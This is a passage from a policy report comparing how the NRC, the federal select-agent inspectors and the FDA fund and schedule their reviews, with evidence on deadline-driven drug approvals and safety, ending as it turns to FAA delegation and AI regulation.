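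Routine work has gone less smoothly. Owners of operating reactors regularly ask to amend their licences, for instance to use a different fuel. At the end of September 2025 the NRC had 192 of these requests open. Over the next nine months it received 358 and completed 244, and the number open rose to 310. A 43-day government shutdown caused some of the backlog, but it kept growing in both of the following quarters. The agency still finished 93.5 percent of these reviews on schedule in the latest quarter, so the delays may not have reached most applicants yet. However, it finished one amendment for a nuclear fuel plant eight months late because it had prioritised other licensing work.

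### Two explanations for the speed

NRC leaders see these results as evidence that the agency used to do a lot of unnecessary work. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he wanted to "do less with less" by dropping tasks that contribute little to safety. The proposed 2027 budget was nearly $80 million lower than 2026's. Nieh attributed savings of 30 full-time equivalents in licensing and 40 in oversight to the ADVANCE Act. Commissioner Douglas Weaver added that reviewers now spend their time on the issues that affect risk most. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the agency's chief data officer also credits AI tools with shortening reviews.

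Crowell told the same hearing that the agency was meeting its targets because it was handling new applications roughly one at a time. He doubted that this would last once applications for several different technologies arrived together, and he worried about whether the agency had the skills to review them. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that people make more mistakes when an organisation rushes them through complex tasks. Crowell and Marzano are Democrats, and Nieh and Weaver are Republicans, but they disagree less than the party split suggests. Weaver agreed that the NRC needed to hire and said it was looking for about 80 people.

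The record so far fits both explanations. TerraPower's review began before the departures, and the reviews that finished in early 2026 relied on staff with years of training. Clinch River's reactor uses familiar water cooling, and the NRC had approved the site for small reactors in 2019, so the speed of that review is weak evidence of how the agency would handle a molten-salt design. Long Mott is a better test, and in mid-2026 its review was on schedule and the environmental part had finished early. Crowell's description slightly understates the load, because the NRC had four new-reactor applications open in September 2025. By June 2026 it had seven.

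These figures don't show whether the reviews are as thorough as they used to be. An agency would finish early and bill fewer hours whether it cut unnecessary questions or missed important problems. To find out which happened, outside engineers could recheck a sample of safety evaluations from before and after 2025 and compare the number of errors. Construction will provide further evidence, since inspectors may find problems that reviewers should have caught.

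### White House control over rules and people

Congress created the NRC in 1975 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to one party, and the president can remove a commissioner only for cause. The White House did not review the agency's rules until February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). According to Camacho, the president decides if OIRA and the NRC can't agree.

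The public can no longer see the drafts that NRC staff send to the commissioners or how the commissioners vote on them (Greenwald, 2026). Greenwald runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors and wants the NRC reformed, so she is unlikely to oppose faster licensing. She argues that OIRA lacks the expertise to judge reactor rules, and that customers abroad value an NRC licence partly because they believe politics didn't influence it. At the Senate hearing, Nieh confirmed that the votes were no longer public and agreed to give senators a record of them.

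White House review has sometimes slowed the agency. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it went to OIRA in July and was still there in February 2026. The NRC completed its new licensing rules for advanced reactors nine months early despite the same review.

The administration has also changed the agency's leadership. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, in June 2025, and Hanson called the dismissal illegal. The NRC's new general counsel, who had just served as the Energy Department's acting general counsel, sits with the new executive director and an Energy Department adviser on a steering committee overseeing the rule rewrite. No commissioner attends its meetings. Nieh told senators that the committee only manages the project and that commissioners can still reject its recommendations. Three current officials, speaking anonymously,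 told Camacho that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Outsiders can't check that claim, but the rules on OIRA review alone show that the commissioners no longer make the final decision on significant regulations.

The Energy Department could soon influence individual licensing decisions. Executive Order 14300 calls for a faster route for designs that the department or the military has approved and tested. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in 2025 that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" such approvals, and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the agencies' meeting said Wright had misdescribed a proposal for them to review designs at the same time. The NRC proposed rules for the faster route in April 2026. The best evidence of its independence will be how often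 it rejects or changes designs that another department has approved.

The administration defends its control of the NRC on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president but not the commissioners. It also blames the old regulatory regime for holding nuclear power back for decades. Some technology investors share this view and have pressed for faster permits. Their support alone doesn't establish regulatory capture, because it isn't yet clear that the industry caused the shift toward presidential control or that the public has lost by it. A president can also weaken a regulator without pressure from the firms it oversees.

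Fee funding did little to protect the NRC. Licensees repay most of its budget, but the hiring freeze applied to executive agencies regardless of how they were funded. OIRA has also reviewed the annual rule that sets the fees. The power to set its own budget would not have helped the NRC much either, because the president could still have fired a commissioner or overruled the agency on a regulation. In 2026, the NRC expected to leave about an eighth of its budgeted staff time unused, so a lack of money was not what kept staffing down.

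## The CDC and USDA inspectors of select-agent laboratories

Taxpayers fund the inspectors who check American laboratories working with anthrax, Ebola virus and similar hazards. The government calls these pathogens and toxins select agents, and its list of them has 63 entries, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Only laboratories registered with the program may hold them, though the program's *FAQ* mentions some exemptions, mostly for clinical and diagnostic laboratories. The program consists of two small offices, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one at the Department of Agriculture (USDA). GAO reported that in fiscal year 2016 the CDC office had about $21 million and the USDA office about $5.5 million. Together that is less than 3 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 budget.

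Congress built the program in response to security scares. In 1996, Congress called for rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, it extended the rules to possession and use, and gave the USDA matching powers over threats to animals and plants. Inspectors therefore focused strongly on theft at first.

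### Two offices and one register

The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the USDA regulates those that threaten animals or crops. Both regulate agents that endanger people and livestock, such as anthrax. A laboratory that works with these shared agents, or with a mix of CDC and USDA agents, can choose which office will be its main contact. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations were registered at the end of that year. The CDC was the lead office for 193 and the USDA for 37, and they jointly oversaw 50 of the total. Neither office has a financial reason to compete for registrations, because a laboratory doesn't bring income to the office it chooses, as a bank does to its regulator.

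An applicant lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks each person's records for serious convictions, unlawful immigration status and other legal bars. The laboratory must also appoint an official responsible for compliance, write security and biosafety plans, and train its staff. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which is valid for up to three years. The program's description of these steps does not include a fee.

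Approval can take years. Of the seven new registrations the program approved in 2024, one came from an application made in 2019 and another from one made in 2022. Some of these applicants were probably still building or fixing their laboratories while they waited, since the program issues a certificate only when an applicant meets every requirement.

### What happens in an inspection

A renewal inspection, normally every three years, covers all of a laboratory's registered rooms and documents. Between renewals, inspectors check the parts of a laboratory where violations are most likely. They also visit before approving some changes, such as new rooms. Some visits are unannounced.

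The lead office decides how many inspectors to send for each inspection, runs the opening and closing meetings, and writes the report. Before a planned visit, the laboratory can see what the team will assess in the program's online system. Inspectors work from checklists. They can settle some items by counting, such as whether the vials in a freezer match the inventory. Other items need judgement, such as whether a biosafety plan suits the experiments or whether the ventilation would keep an airborne pathogen inside the room.

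After the visit, the team decides which findings break a rule, grades them by severity and consults lawyers if a rule's meaning is unclear. It aims to send the final report within 30 business days, counting from the Monday after the inspection. If it finds an immediate threat, it tells the laboratory at once and sends a formal notice within 10 business days. The program sent two of these notices in 2025.

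The laboratory then uploads proof that it has corrected each problem. If its failings are systemic, it can join a voluntary corrective action plan. Otherwise it has 30 days to resolve them before it risks losing its registration. The program can also refer a laboratory for possible fines or report suspected crimes to the FBI. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It started one corrective action plan and referred one laboratory over its inventory and records.

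The Federal Select Agent Program treats the small number of compliance problems in 2024 as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may well be true, but the number would also be small if inspectors had missed problems.

### How much work each inspector has

| 2024 | CDC | USDA | Joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations, by lead office | 193 | 37 | – | 230 |
| Inspections | 119 | 24 | 53 | 196 |
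| Changes to registrations approved after review | 746 | 214 | – | 960 |
| Transfers of select agents approved | 137 | 94 | – | 231 |

The annual report has no section on staff or budgets, so a workload estimate has to rely on an older count of inspectors. Samuel Edwin, then head of the CDC office, told a hearing in November 2017 that he had 51 inspector positions, plus support staff (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Concerns over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens*, 2018). When a congressman asked Freeda Isaac, who ran the USDA office, how many staff she had, she described eight recent hires but gave no total.

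The CDC took part in 172 inspections in 2024, 119 alone and 53 with the USDA. If it still had 51 inspectors, that was about 3.4 inspections per inspector. The figure looks low because it doesn't account for team size. With teams of four, each inspector would have made 13 or 14 trips on average.

Edwin also estimated that inspectors spent about 25 percent of their time on travel and inspections, down from 45 percent before the office hired more inspectors. At that rate, 51 inspectors working 220 days a year would have about 2,800 days for visits, or around 16 for each of the 172 inspections. That is enough to send four people for four days, including travel. This calculation mixes figures from 2017 and 2024, so it is rough.

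Reports now come out much faster than they did in 2016. That year the CDC took up to 224 days to issue a report, and about 27 percent of the Federal Select Agent Program's reports missed the 30-day target. Between 2022 and 2024 every report was on time. In 2025 the program issued 164 final reports, 88 percent of them within 30 business days, according to its summary for that year. The average was 19 business days. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November delayed 19 of the 20 late reports.

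Seven of those 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 still had no report at the end of the year. This implies about 169 inspections in 2025, 14 percent fewer than in 2024. The shutdown lasted 12 percent of the year, so it could explain most of the drop.

A faster report lets a laboratory fix a known hazard sooner. But report times and inspections per inspector don't measure how many hazards the team missed, and an office under pressure could improve both figures by shortening its visits.

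### What reviewers found about the inspectors' skills

In 2015 the CDC's director ordered a 90-day internal review of its select-agent office. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* records that some laboratories had complained about differences in inspectors' skills and approach. The reviewers wanted the office to identify which checklist items inspectors could check by counting, and to focus extra guidance and training on those that required judgement.

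Counting is easier to standardise, but it may do little for safety. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) drew on a meeting of 18 outside experts and interviews with people at 18 registered laboratories. Many said that inspectors spent too long counting vials and checking inventory records. A thief could take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more of the pathogen without changing the number of vials. Laboratory staff also described inspectors checking that someone listed as "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Recent high-profile incidents at registered laboratories had involved safety lapses, and nobody had reported a theft in well over a decade.

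Laboratories have an interest in lighter inspections, and GAO warned that its sample of 18 laboratories was not representative. But many of the experts, who had no such stake, made the same criticism. Edwin defended inventories, saying they discourage insider theft and help staff know where dangerous material is. Both points seem reasonable, but they don't show that inspectors should have spent so much time checking inventories.

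The program also missed some failures of the kind that worried the experts. Laboratories often try to inactivate pathogens, which means making them harmless while preserving features they want to study. If inactivation fails, researchers may unknowingly handle live anthrax. The program counted 10 such failures from 2003 to 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, an earlier report with the same main title, identified 11 more. A major reason was that the program's incident form did not require laboratories to identify these failures. The program issued new rules on inactivation in January 2017 and changed the form later that year.

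Because of staff shortages, employees sometimes worked outside their usual roles. GAO found a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems, and USDA managers filling in as the office's training specialist and scientific officer. GAO did not measure how often this happened. Edwin told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that most CDC inspectors had worked in select-agent laboratories, and that about 65 percent had doctorates and the rest master's degrees. But a microbiologist can't necessarily judge an air-handling system, so a small office with well-qualified inspectors can still lack a skill it needs on a particular visit.

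GAO also criticised the two offices for having no joint plan to assess their staffing and training needs. They have since carried out those assessments and created 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. They also schedule inspections using scores based on a laboratory's size, agents and past violations. GAO had asked the offices to identify which laboratory activities carried the most risk. The scores rank whole laboratories instead, but GAO accepted them as sufficient. It has closed all 11 of its 2017 recommendations as implemented. Its explanations for closing them rely on program documents and officials' statements, which show that the offices acted but not that inspectors now find more faults.

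### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

The CDC and the USDA both run registered laboratories. Until 2012 the CDC office inspected the CDC's own laboratories. That year, after questions from the press and Congress, the two agencies agreed that the USDA would lead those inspections. The CDC did not get the same role at the USDA's laboratories until 2015. Isaac attributed the delay to doubts about whether the CDC had legal authority over laboratories that held only animal or plant agents. GAO later found that the agencies had not always followed the agreement.

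Each agency leads the inspections of the other's laboratories and controls the reports, but this doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. CDC inspectors still join the teams that visit CDC laboratories because they know the human pathogens, and USDA inspectors still join visits to USDA laboratories. The program also takes technical advice from scientists who work at laboratories it regulates, although officials say this advice doesn't cover how to apply the rules.

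The program's defenders argue that this closeness gives it access to scarce expertise. Isaac made this argument at the hearing when Representative Joe Barton asked why Congress shouldn't create a separate inspection agency. Barton replied that an independent agency could consult the same experts. Britain does roughly what he suggested. Its Health and Safety Executive runs none of the laboratories it inspects and draws on an expert advisory committee.

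It is hard to say whether the conflict has made inspectors lenient. According to the hearing's chairman, the health department's inspector general reported in 2015 that the CDC had been referred for violations more often than any other registered organisation. This reflects badly on the CDC's laboratories, but suggests that the program was willing to report its own parent agency. A better test would be to compare how inspectors graded similar faults at the agencies' own laboratories and at universities, before and after the 2012 agreement.

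The program has since adopted written procedures to enforce the agreement, and the two directors meet every two weeks to plan inspections. An outside review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence. Both offices are still part of agencies that run regulated laboratories.

### A budget without a paying client

Because the program doesn't depend on fees, it loses no income when a laboratory closes or when inspectors refuse to register one. This removes one route to capture, but two of the organisations the program regulates still influence what it can spend. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who presented GAO's findings at the hearing, pointed out that the two offices' budgets come through the CDC and the USDA's animal and plant health service. Each parent agency has to weigh the inspectors' needs against its many other activities, which include running laboratories that the program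 inspects.

The select agent program's budget also does not necessarily grow with its workload. Each additional laboratory means more inspections and paperwork but brings in no money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can bill the applicant when it reviews another reactor application, although Congress still has to approve the spending. The USDA office set out its staffing needs in a five-year plan in 2015 and received funding for eight more people in 2017. The CDC office added inspectors over roughly the same period, after heavy workloads had delayed its reports.

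Charging laboratories might not be an improvement. The 2016 budget, split equally among the 276 organisations then registered, would have come to about $96,000 each. Government bodies make up 42 percent of the register and universities another 36 percent, so much of the money would come from other public budgets. Some small laboratories might also give up their select agents rather than pay a fee that size. That would leave fewer places where an accident could happen, but it could also leave fewer laboratories able to identify a dangerous pathogen during an outbreak.

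Relying on appropriations has been easier because the number of registered organisations fell from 276 in 2016 to 230 in 2024. Annual inspections rose from 181 to 196 over the same period. Only three organisations applied to register in 2024. The program has not recently faced a surge in applications, so its record provides little evidence of how well a regulator could handle one on a fixed budget.

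### Whether a small expert staff is enough

The safety record of the Federal Select Agent Program supports the view that it is technically capable of regulating these laboratories. The program reports that, since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. In 2024 inspectors made enough visits to cover 85 percent of registered organisations, but they visited some more than once, so the share they reached was lower. The agents that laboratories most often register have stayed the same for eight years, so an inspector's knowledge doesn't go out of date quickly.

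But serious outbreaks are rare enough that a clean record is weak evidence. If regulated laboratories caused a fatal outbreak once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would still be about one in three. Some of the near misses were also serious. A Defense Department laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The shipments were discovered only in 2015, more than a decade after the program gained the power to inspect.

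One registration can cover several laboratories, and Denigan-Macauley agreed at the hearing that the 276 organisations might have had 1,200 or more laboratories in total. The register also leaves out laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, such as West Nile virus, but with none on the list. In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

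Even listed agents turn up in places that inspectors have no reason to visit. In 2014, workers found decades-old vials of smallpox in an unregistered Food and Drug Administration storage room. More commonly, a hospital laboratory may test a patient's sample without suspecting that it contains a select agent. In 2024, 945 people received medical checks or treatment after possible exposure to a select agent, and 876 of them were at unregistered laboratories. None of them fell ill.

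A staff of this size can probably visit a few hundred registered organisations often enough, but it is less certain to have the right specialist for each visit. More frequent inspections of registered laboratories would also do little about exposures that happen elsewhere.

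## Drug-review fees and deadlines at the Food and Drug Administration

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is still writing its rule on binding deadlines, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to target dates since the early 1990s. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised faster reviews. The arrangement is old enough that researchers have checked what later happened to drugs approved just before a target date.

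### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about refusals. Drug companies wanted earlier sales, and patient groups, including AIDS activists, wanted earlier access to treatment. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees, and the agency would use them to hire reviewers and aim to finish nine in ten reviews by a target date. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the fees as paid in exchange for the agency meeting published performance goals.

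The FDA's review time is counted from the day a company submits its application. The original targets were six months for a priority drug, meaning one that promises a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard drug. The 1997 renewal cut the standard target to 10 months. Each target covers only one round of review, so the FDA can meet it by turning the application down. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit.

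No law obliges the FDA to meet these targets. They appear in a "commitment letter" that the agency negotiates with industry before each renewal of its power to charge fees. But that power expires every five years, so if the FDA kept missing them, it would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers.

### What companies pay

In fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application that needs clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. An application that doesn't need such data costs half as much. The fee is due on submission, whatever the agency later decides. After approval, the company pays an annual fee for each product. In 2025 companies paid $1.123 billion in annual fees on 2,781 products, or about $404,000 each.

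Congress intends annual fees to supply 80 percent of fee income and application fees the other 20 percent, which makes the total fairly steady. In 2024 application fees came in 25 percent below their estimate, but annual fees came in 6 percent above theirs, and the total was off by about 0.1 percent.

FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives the latest full accounts:

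| Fiscal year 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Total spending on drug review | 1,758.6 |
| Paid from fees | 1,359.7 (77%) |
| Paid by taxpayers | 399.0 (23%) |
| Fees collected that year, after refunds | 1,457.9 |
| Unspent fees at the end of the year | 413.9 |

Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA doesn't bill by the hour. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* describes the fees as a pool that the agency can spend on any activity the law allows, so a difficult application costs its sponsor no more than an easy one. In 2025, the agency received the equivalent of 119 applications, counting each one without clinical data as half, and waived or excepted the fee for 51 of them. Most of those 51 were for rare-disease drugs or came from small firms applying for the first time.

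A formula in the Act sets the yearly fee total by taking the previous year's base and adding inflation, money for agreed new posts and an allowance for any lasting rise in workload. The allowance is meant to help the agency handle a wave of licence applications, but only works if the agency can recruit. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's drugs centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts created under the allowance, and the biologics centre, which reviews vaccines and gene therapies, had added none.

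### The floor under taxpayers' spending

Without a safeguard, Congress could have cut the FDA's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar companies paid in fees, leaving the agency with no more reviewers and more dependent on the companies it regulates. The Act therefore attaches three conditions to the fees.

Congress must appropriate at least as much for the FDA's salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 this required about $1.59 billion, and Congress provided $3.52 billion. An appropriations act must also specify how much the agency may collect. Finally, the FDA must itself spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, again based on 1997:

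$147.96 million × 1.9436 (the rise in consumer prices) = $287.6 million

The agency spent $399.0 million, $111 million above the floor. Spending less than the floor would put the fees at risk, so a fairly small cut in taxpayers' money could cost the agency more than a billion dollars. That gives Congress and the White House a strong reason not to cut below the floor.

But the floor has not preserved the original balance, because it rises only with consumer prices and fee income has grown much faster. Fees brought in $329 million over the first five years of the programme and $5.26 billion over the five years to 2022. In 2025 the floor equalled 16 percent of the cost of drug review, so Congress could let the taxpayers' share fall from 23 percent to about that level and still meet the condition.

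The fees can pay for prescription drug reviews, related inspections and much of the monitoring of side effects after approval, but not for checks on advertising once a drug is on sale or most other enforcement after approval. That enforcement depends on appropriations, so a budget cut could weaken it even while fees keep reviews running.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The FDA lost staff to layoffs and voluntary departures in 2025. AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* argued that this put the fee programmes in extreme jeopardy. The agency may spend industry fees only if its taxpayer-funded spending meets a minimum. Laying off taxpayer-funded staff reduces that spending, so layoffs meant to save public money could also end the agency's right to spend the fees.

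The prescription drug programme stayed well above its floor that year. There was more concern about the separate programme for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, because it had come close to its floor before. According to Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees*, employees could face criminal penalties if that programme missed its floor.

The effect on reviewers is harder to measure. Payroll paid from prescription drug fees rose by 6 percent, from $918 million to $972 million, and industry negotiators asked why, as Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reported. Total staff time also rose, but not in the centre that reviews most drugs:

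| Full-time equivalents on drug review | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs centre | 3,528 | 3,487 |
| Biologics centre | 999 | 1,095 |
| Inspections office | 169 | 139 |
| Headquarters | 288 | 411 |
| Devices centre | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 5,001 | 5,153 |

These figures probably understate the losses. They cover October 2024 to September 2025, so someone who left in the spring still counts for half a year. The FDA also counts approved leave as time worked, so the figures may include people waiting at home for their dismissal to take effect.

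A lack of money did not constrain the Food and Drug Administration. Its spending on contracts and other operating costs fell by a third, and its unspent fees grew by $117 million. As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, industry fees did not protect the agency from government-wide staff cuts.

Reviews have mostly stayed on time, though, as with the nuclear reviews, this does not show that they were thorough. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* records that the agency met all 10 of its review goals for applications received in 2024. For applications received in 2025, it can meet at most eight. Its reviews of entirely new drugs had all been on time so far, but many were still under way.

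### Faster decisions, bunched before the deadline

The average time to approve a drug fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because the fees, the extra reviewers and the targets arrived together, one can't tell from the drop how much each contributed. The extra reviewers would probably have sped up approvals even without targets.

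The timing of individual approvals gives better evidence of the targets' effects. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve the drug if it had not already done so, allowing for staff numbers and which of the 50 largest companies had applied.

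For priority drugs under the six-month target, the chance of approval was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

Standard drugs provide a further check. When their review target moved from 12 months to 10, the cluster of approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. Companies paid fees throughout, so the fees alone can't explain the shift, and the targets clearly influenced when the FDA made its decisions.

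### Whether approvals near the deadline were less safe

Since a cluster of approvals alone doesn't show harm, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before a target date with drugs approved at other times. They used 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and controlled for the disease treated, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

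| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges, which follow from the paper's standard errors, are wide, so the data support a higher risk of warnings and withdrawals much better than they support any particular multiple. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance. Safety alerts were also more common for drugs approved just before the deadline.

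An alternative explanation is that these drugs were riskier to begin with, since easy applications may be approved early, leaving those that raise doubts until the deadline. Carpenter's team addressed this by matching drugs with similar characteristics, and by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved at the same stage of review before 1992. The association remained, although its size varied between methods. Matching can't account for differences missing from the data, such as a reviewer's unrecorded doubts about a trial.

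The team suspected that the harm came from the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time at this stage. A drug can be worth approving and still cause injuries because its label recommends too high a dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines. There was weaker evidence that committees were even less common for drugs approved just before the deadline, since that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

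Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had reported a similar link in a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine article. FDA officials challenged its data, which the three researchers then corrected. The 2012 study covered a longer period and found the link again. But Carpenter led both studies, which probably included many of the same drugs, so the second is not an independent replication.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the result is. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites the 2008 challenge and a 2017 study by Schick and colleagues as evidence against the original findings, but its own results support the broader idea that haste is harmful. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if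 approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe.

Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The team had side-effect data only for America and Europe. Because widely used drugs attract more reports, it also ran a check on American data that adjusted for how much each drug was used. The team found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to get a December decision.

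The December surge doesn't match any official target. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a regulator trying to meet an annual total would rush then. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a natural break. They suggest this leads to approvals rather than refusals because the public can count approvals at once, while side effects may take years to emerge.

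Speed also has benefits, which neither study measures. A drug that arrives a year earlier may save more people than a rushed label harms, and both teams accept that the overall effect could be positive. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites a newer study in The Review of Economics and Statistics as evidence that regulators can bring drugs to market faster without making them less safe. This needn't conflict with Carpenter's result. A short review can still be careful if the agency has enough staff and settles the hard questions early, because the danger comes from rushing them in the final weeks.

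### How industry helps to write the terms

The current fee law expires in September 2027, and a new agreement would run from October 2027 to September 2032. The FDA opened the process with a public meeting in July 2025. That autumn, its negotiators began meeting selected members of trade groups to agree on what the agency would do in return for the fees. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counted 127 negotiating sessions before the talks finished in May 2026.

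Patients and consumers had a smaller part. The FDA consulted them separately from industry, and the meeting on 20 May was the seventh in the series, according to FDA (2026) minutes. The agency scheduled half an hour for it, to confirm that the talks with industry were over. At the April meeting, according to separate FDA (2026) minutes, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. By then the agency was presenting an agreement it had largely settled with industry.

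Industry influenced the terms meant to get companies to run more of their early human trials in the United States. The administration first proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trial abroad. By April 2026 this had become a $2 million discount for running it in the United States, as BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported. The concession affects companies' costs but has little to do with whether the FDA approves unsafe drugs.

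The draft letter, released in August 2026, may also relieve some deadline pressure. It would let the FDA extend a target date once at its discretion, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A reviewer with an unresolved question could then ask for more time instead of approving or refusing the drug. How much this helps will depend on how willing managers are to grant extensions. BIO, the biotechnology trade group that helped lead industry's side of the talks, has endorsed the letter.

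The public comment period closed on 16 October 2026. The FDA can still revise the letter before sending its recommendations to Congress, which are due by 15 January 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). Congress could rewrite the agreement, but if it passes nothing by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees that cover about three-quarters of the cost of drug review. At the end of fiscal year 2025, its reserve would have lasted 11 and a half weeks.

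Both the agency and industry therefore want a deal that Congress can pass quickly, and lawmakers can use the deadline as leverage. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) reported that recent renewals had all taken unexpected turns and that the Trump administration appeared to have put aside its long-standing unease with the fees.

### The money, the deadline and the negotiations

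The FDA's fees, deadlines and negotiations could make the agency lenient in different ways, though critics of the fees often treat all three as a single problem.

The fees give a reviewer little reason to approve a particular drug. The company has already paid, and the agency keeps the fee if it completes the review and rejects the drug. Approval adds a product on which the company owes an annual fee, but the formula sets the target for total fee income first and then divides it among the products, so one more approval mostly makes the fee on each product slightly smaller.

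Fee funding alone can't explain the safety difference Carpenter found either, since both groups of drugs went through the same fee-funded system. But this comparison would miss a bias that affected every decision equally. If dependence on industry had made the whole agency slightly more lenient, drugs approved at the deadline and at other times would both be less safe, and the difference between them might not change. Comparing applicants that pay fees with those that are exempt wouldn't show whether this had happened, because exempt drugs often treat rare diseases and all the fees go into one pool. Experiments in other fields that change who pays the judge are a better test.

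The evidence against deadlines is much stronger than the evidence against fees. The timing of approvals shifted when the deadlines changed, and two research teams studying different kinds of deadline found more safety problems among rushed drugs. The December surges in approvals suggest that officials can rush even without a fee agreement, so funding reviews through taxes would not necessarily solve the problem. A legislature could also impose the same deadlines on a tax-funded agency, which would cause the same rush.

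The negotiations matter mainly because they produce the deadlines, but they also affect the agency's broader priorities. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a critique that calls for structural reform of the FDA, links the successive fee laws to faster reviews and a more cooperative relationship between agency and industry. The current commitment letter includes new kinds of meetings for companies and more hiring, which industry welcomed. Closer contact can help reviewers understand a drug, but it can also make them see the company as a partner to whom they owe an approval. No study cited here separates those effects or shows that industry's role in the negotiations has changed decisions on individual drugs.

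This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Industry pressed for the targets, but so did patients, who had their own reasons to want faster decisions. The evidence for capture would be stronger if companies had knowingly resisted changes that would have made late-stage reviews safer. Companies accepted an optional extension in the new draft, which is, if anything, evidence against capture.

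The extension could also help researchers separate the causes. If Congress enacts it, fees and negotiations will continue while some reviewers get more time. Researchers could then check whether approvals still cluster before the original date, and whether drugs that received an extension have fewer problems than similar drugs approved without one. They would have to allow for managers granting extensions to the most troublesome applications, and they would need several years of safety reports.

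## Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's own employees

In the United States, aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying, or licensing, their aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Letting people outside the regulator do part of its review is called delegation. The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on air tickets, freight and fuel, and the rest from general taxation, and Congress decides how much it may spend. It doesn't depend on licence fees from aircraft makers. At the FDA, by contrast, drug companies pay for most of the reviews, but government employees carry them out. Aviation's record with delegation is relevant to AI because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an aviation-style regulator for AI.

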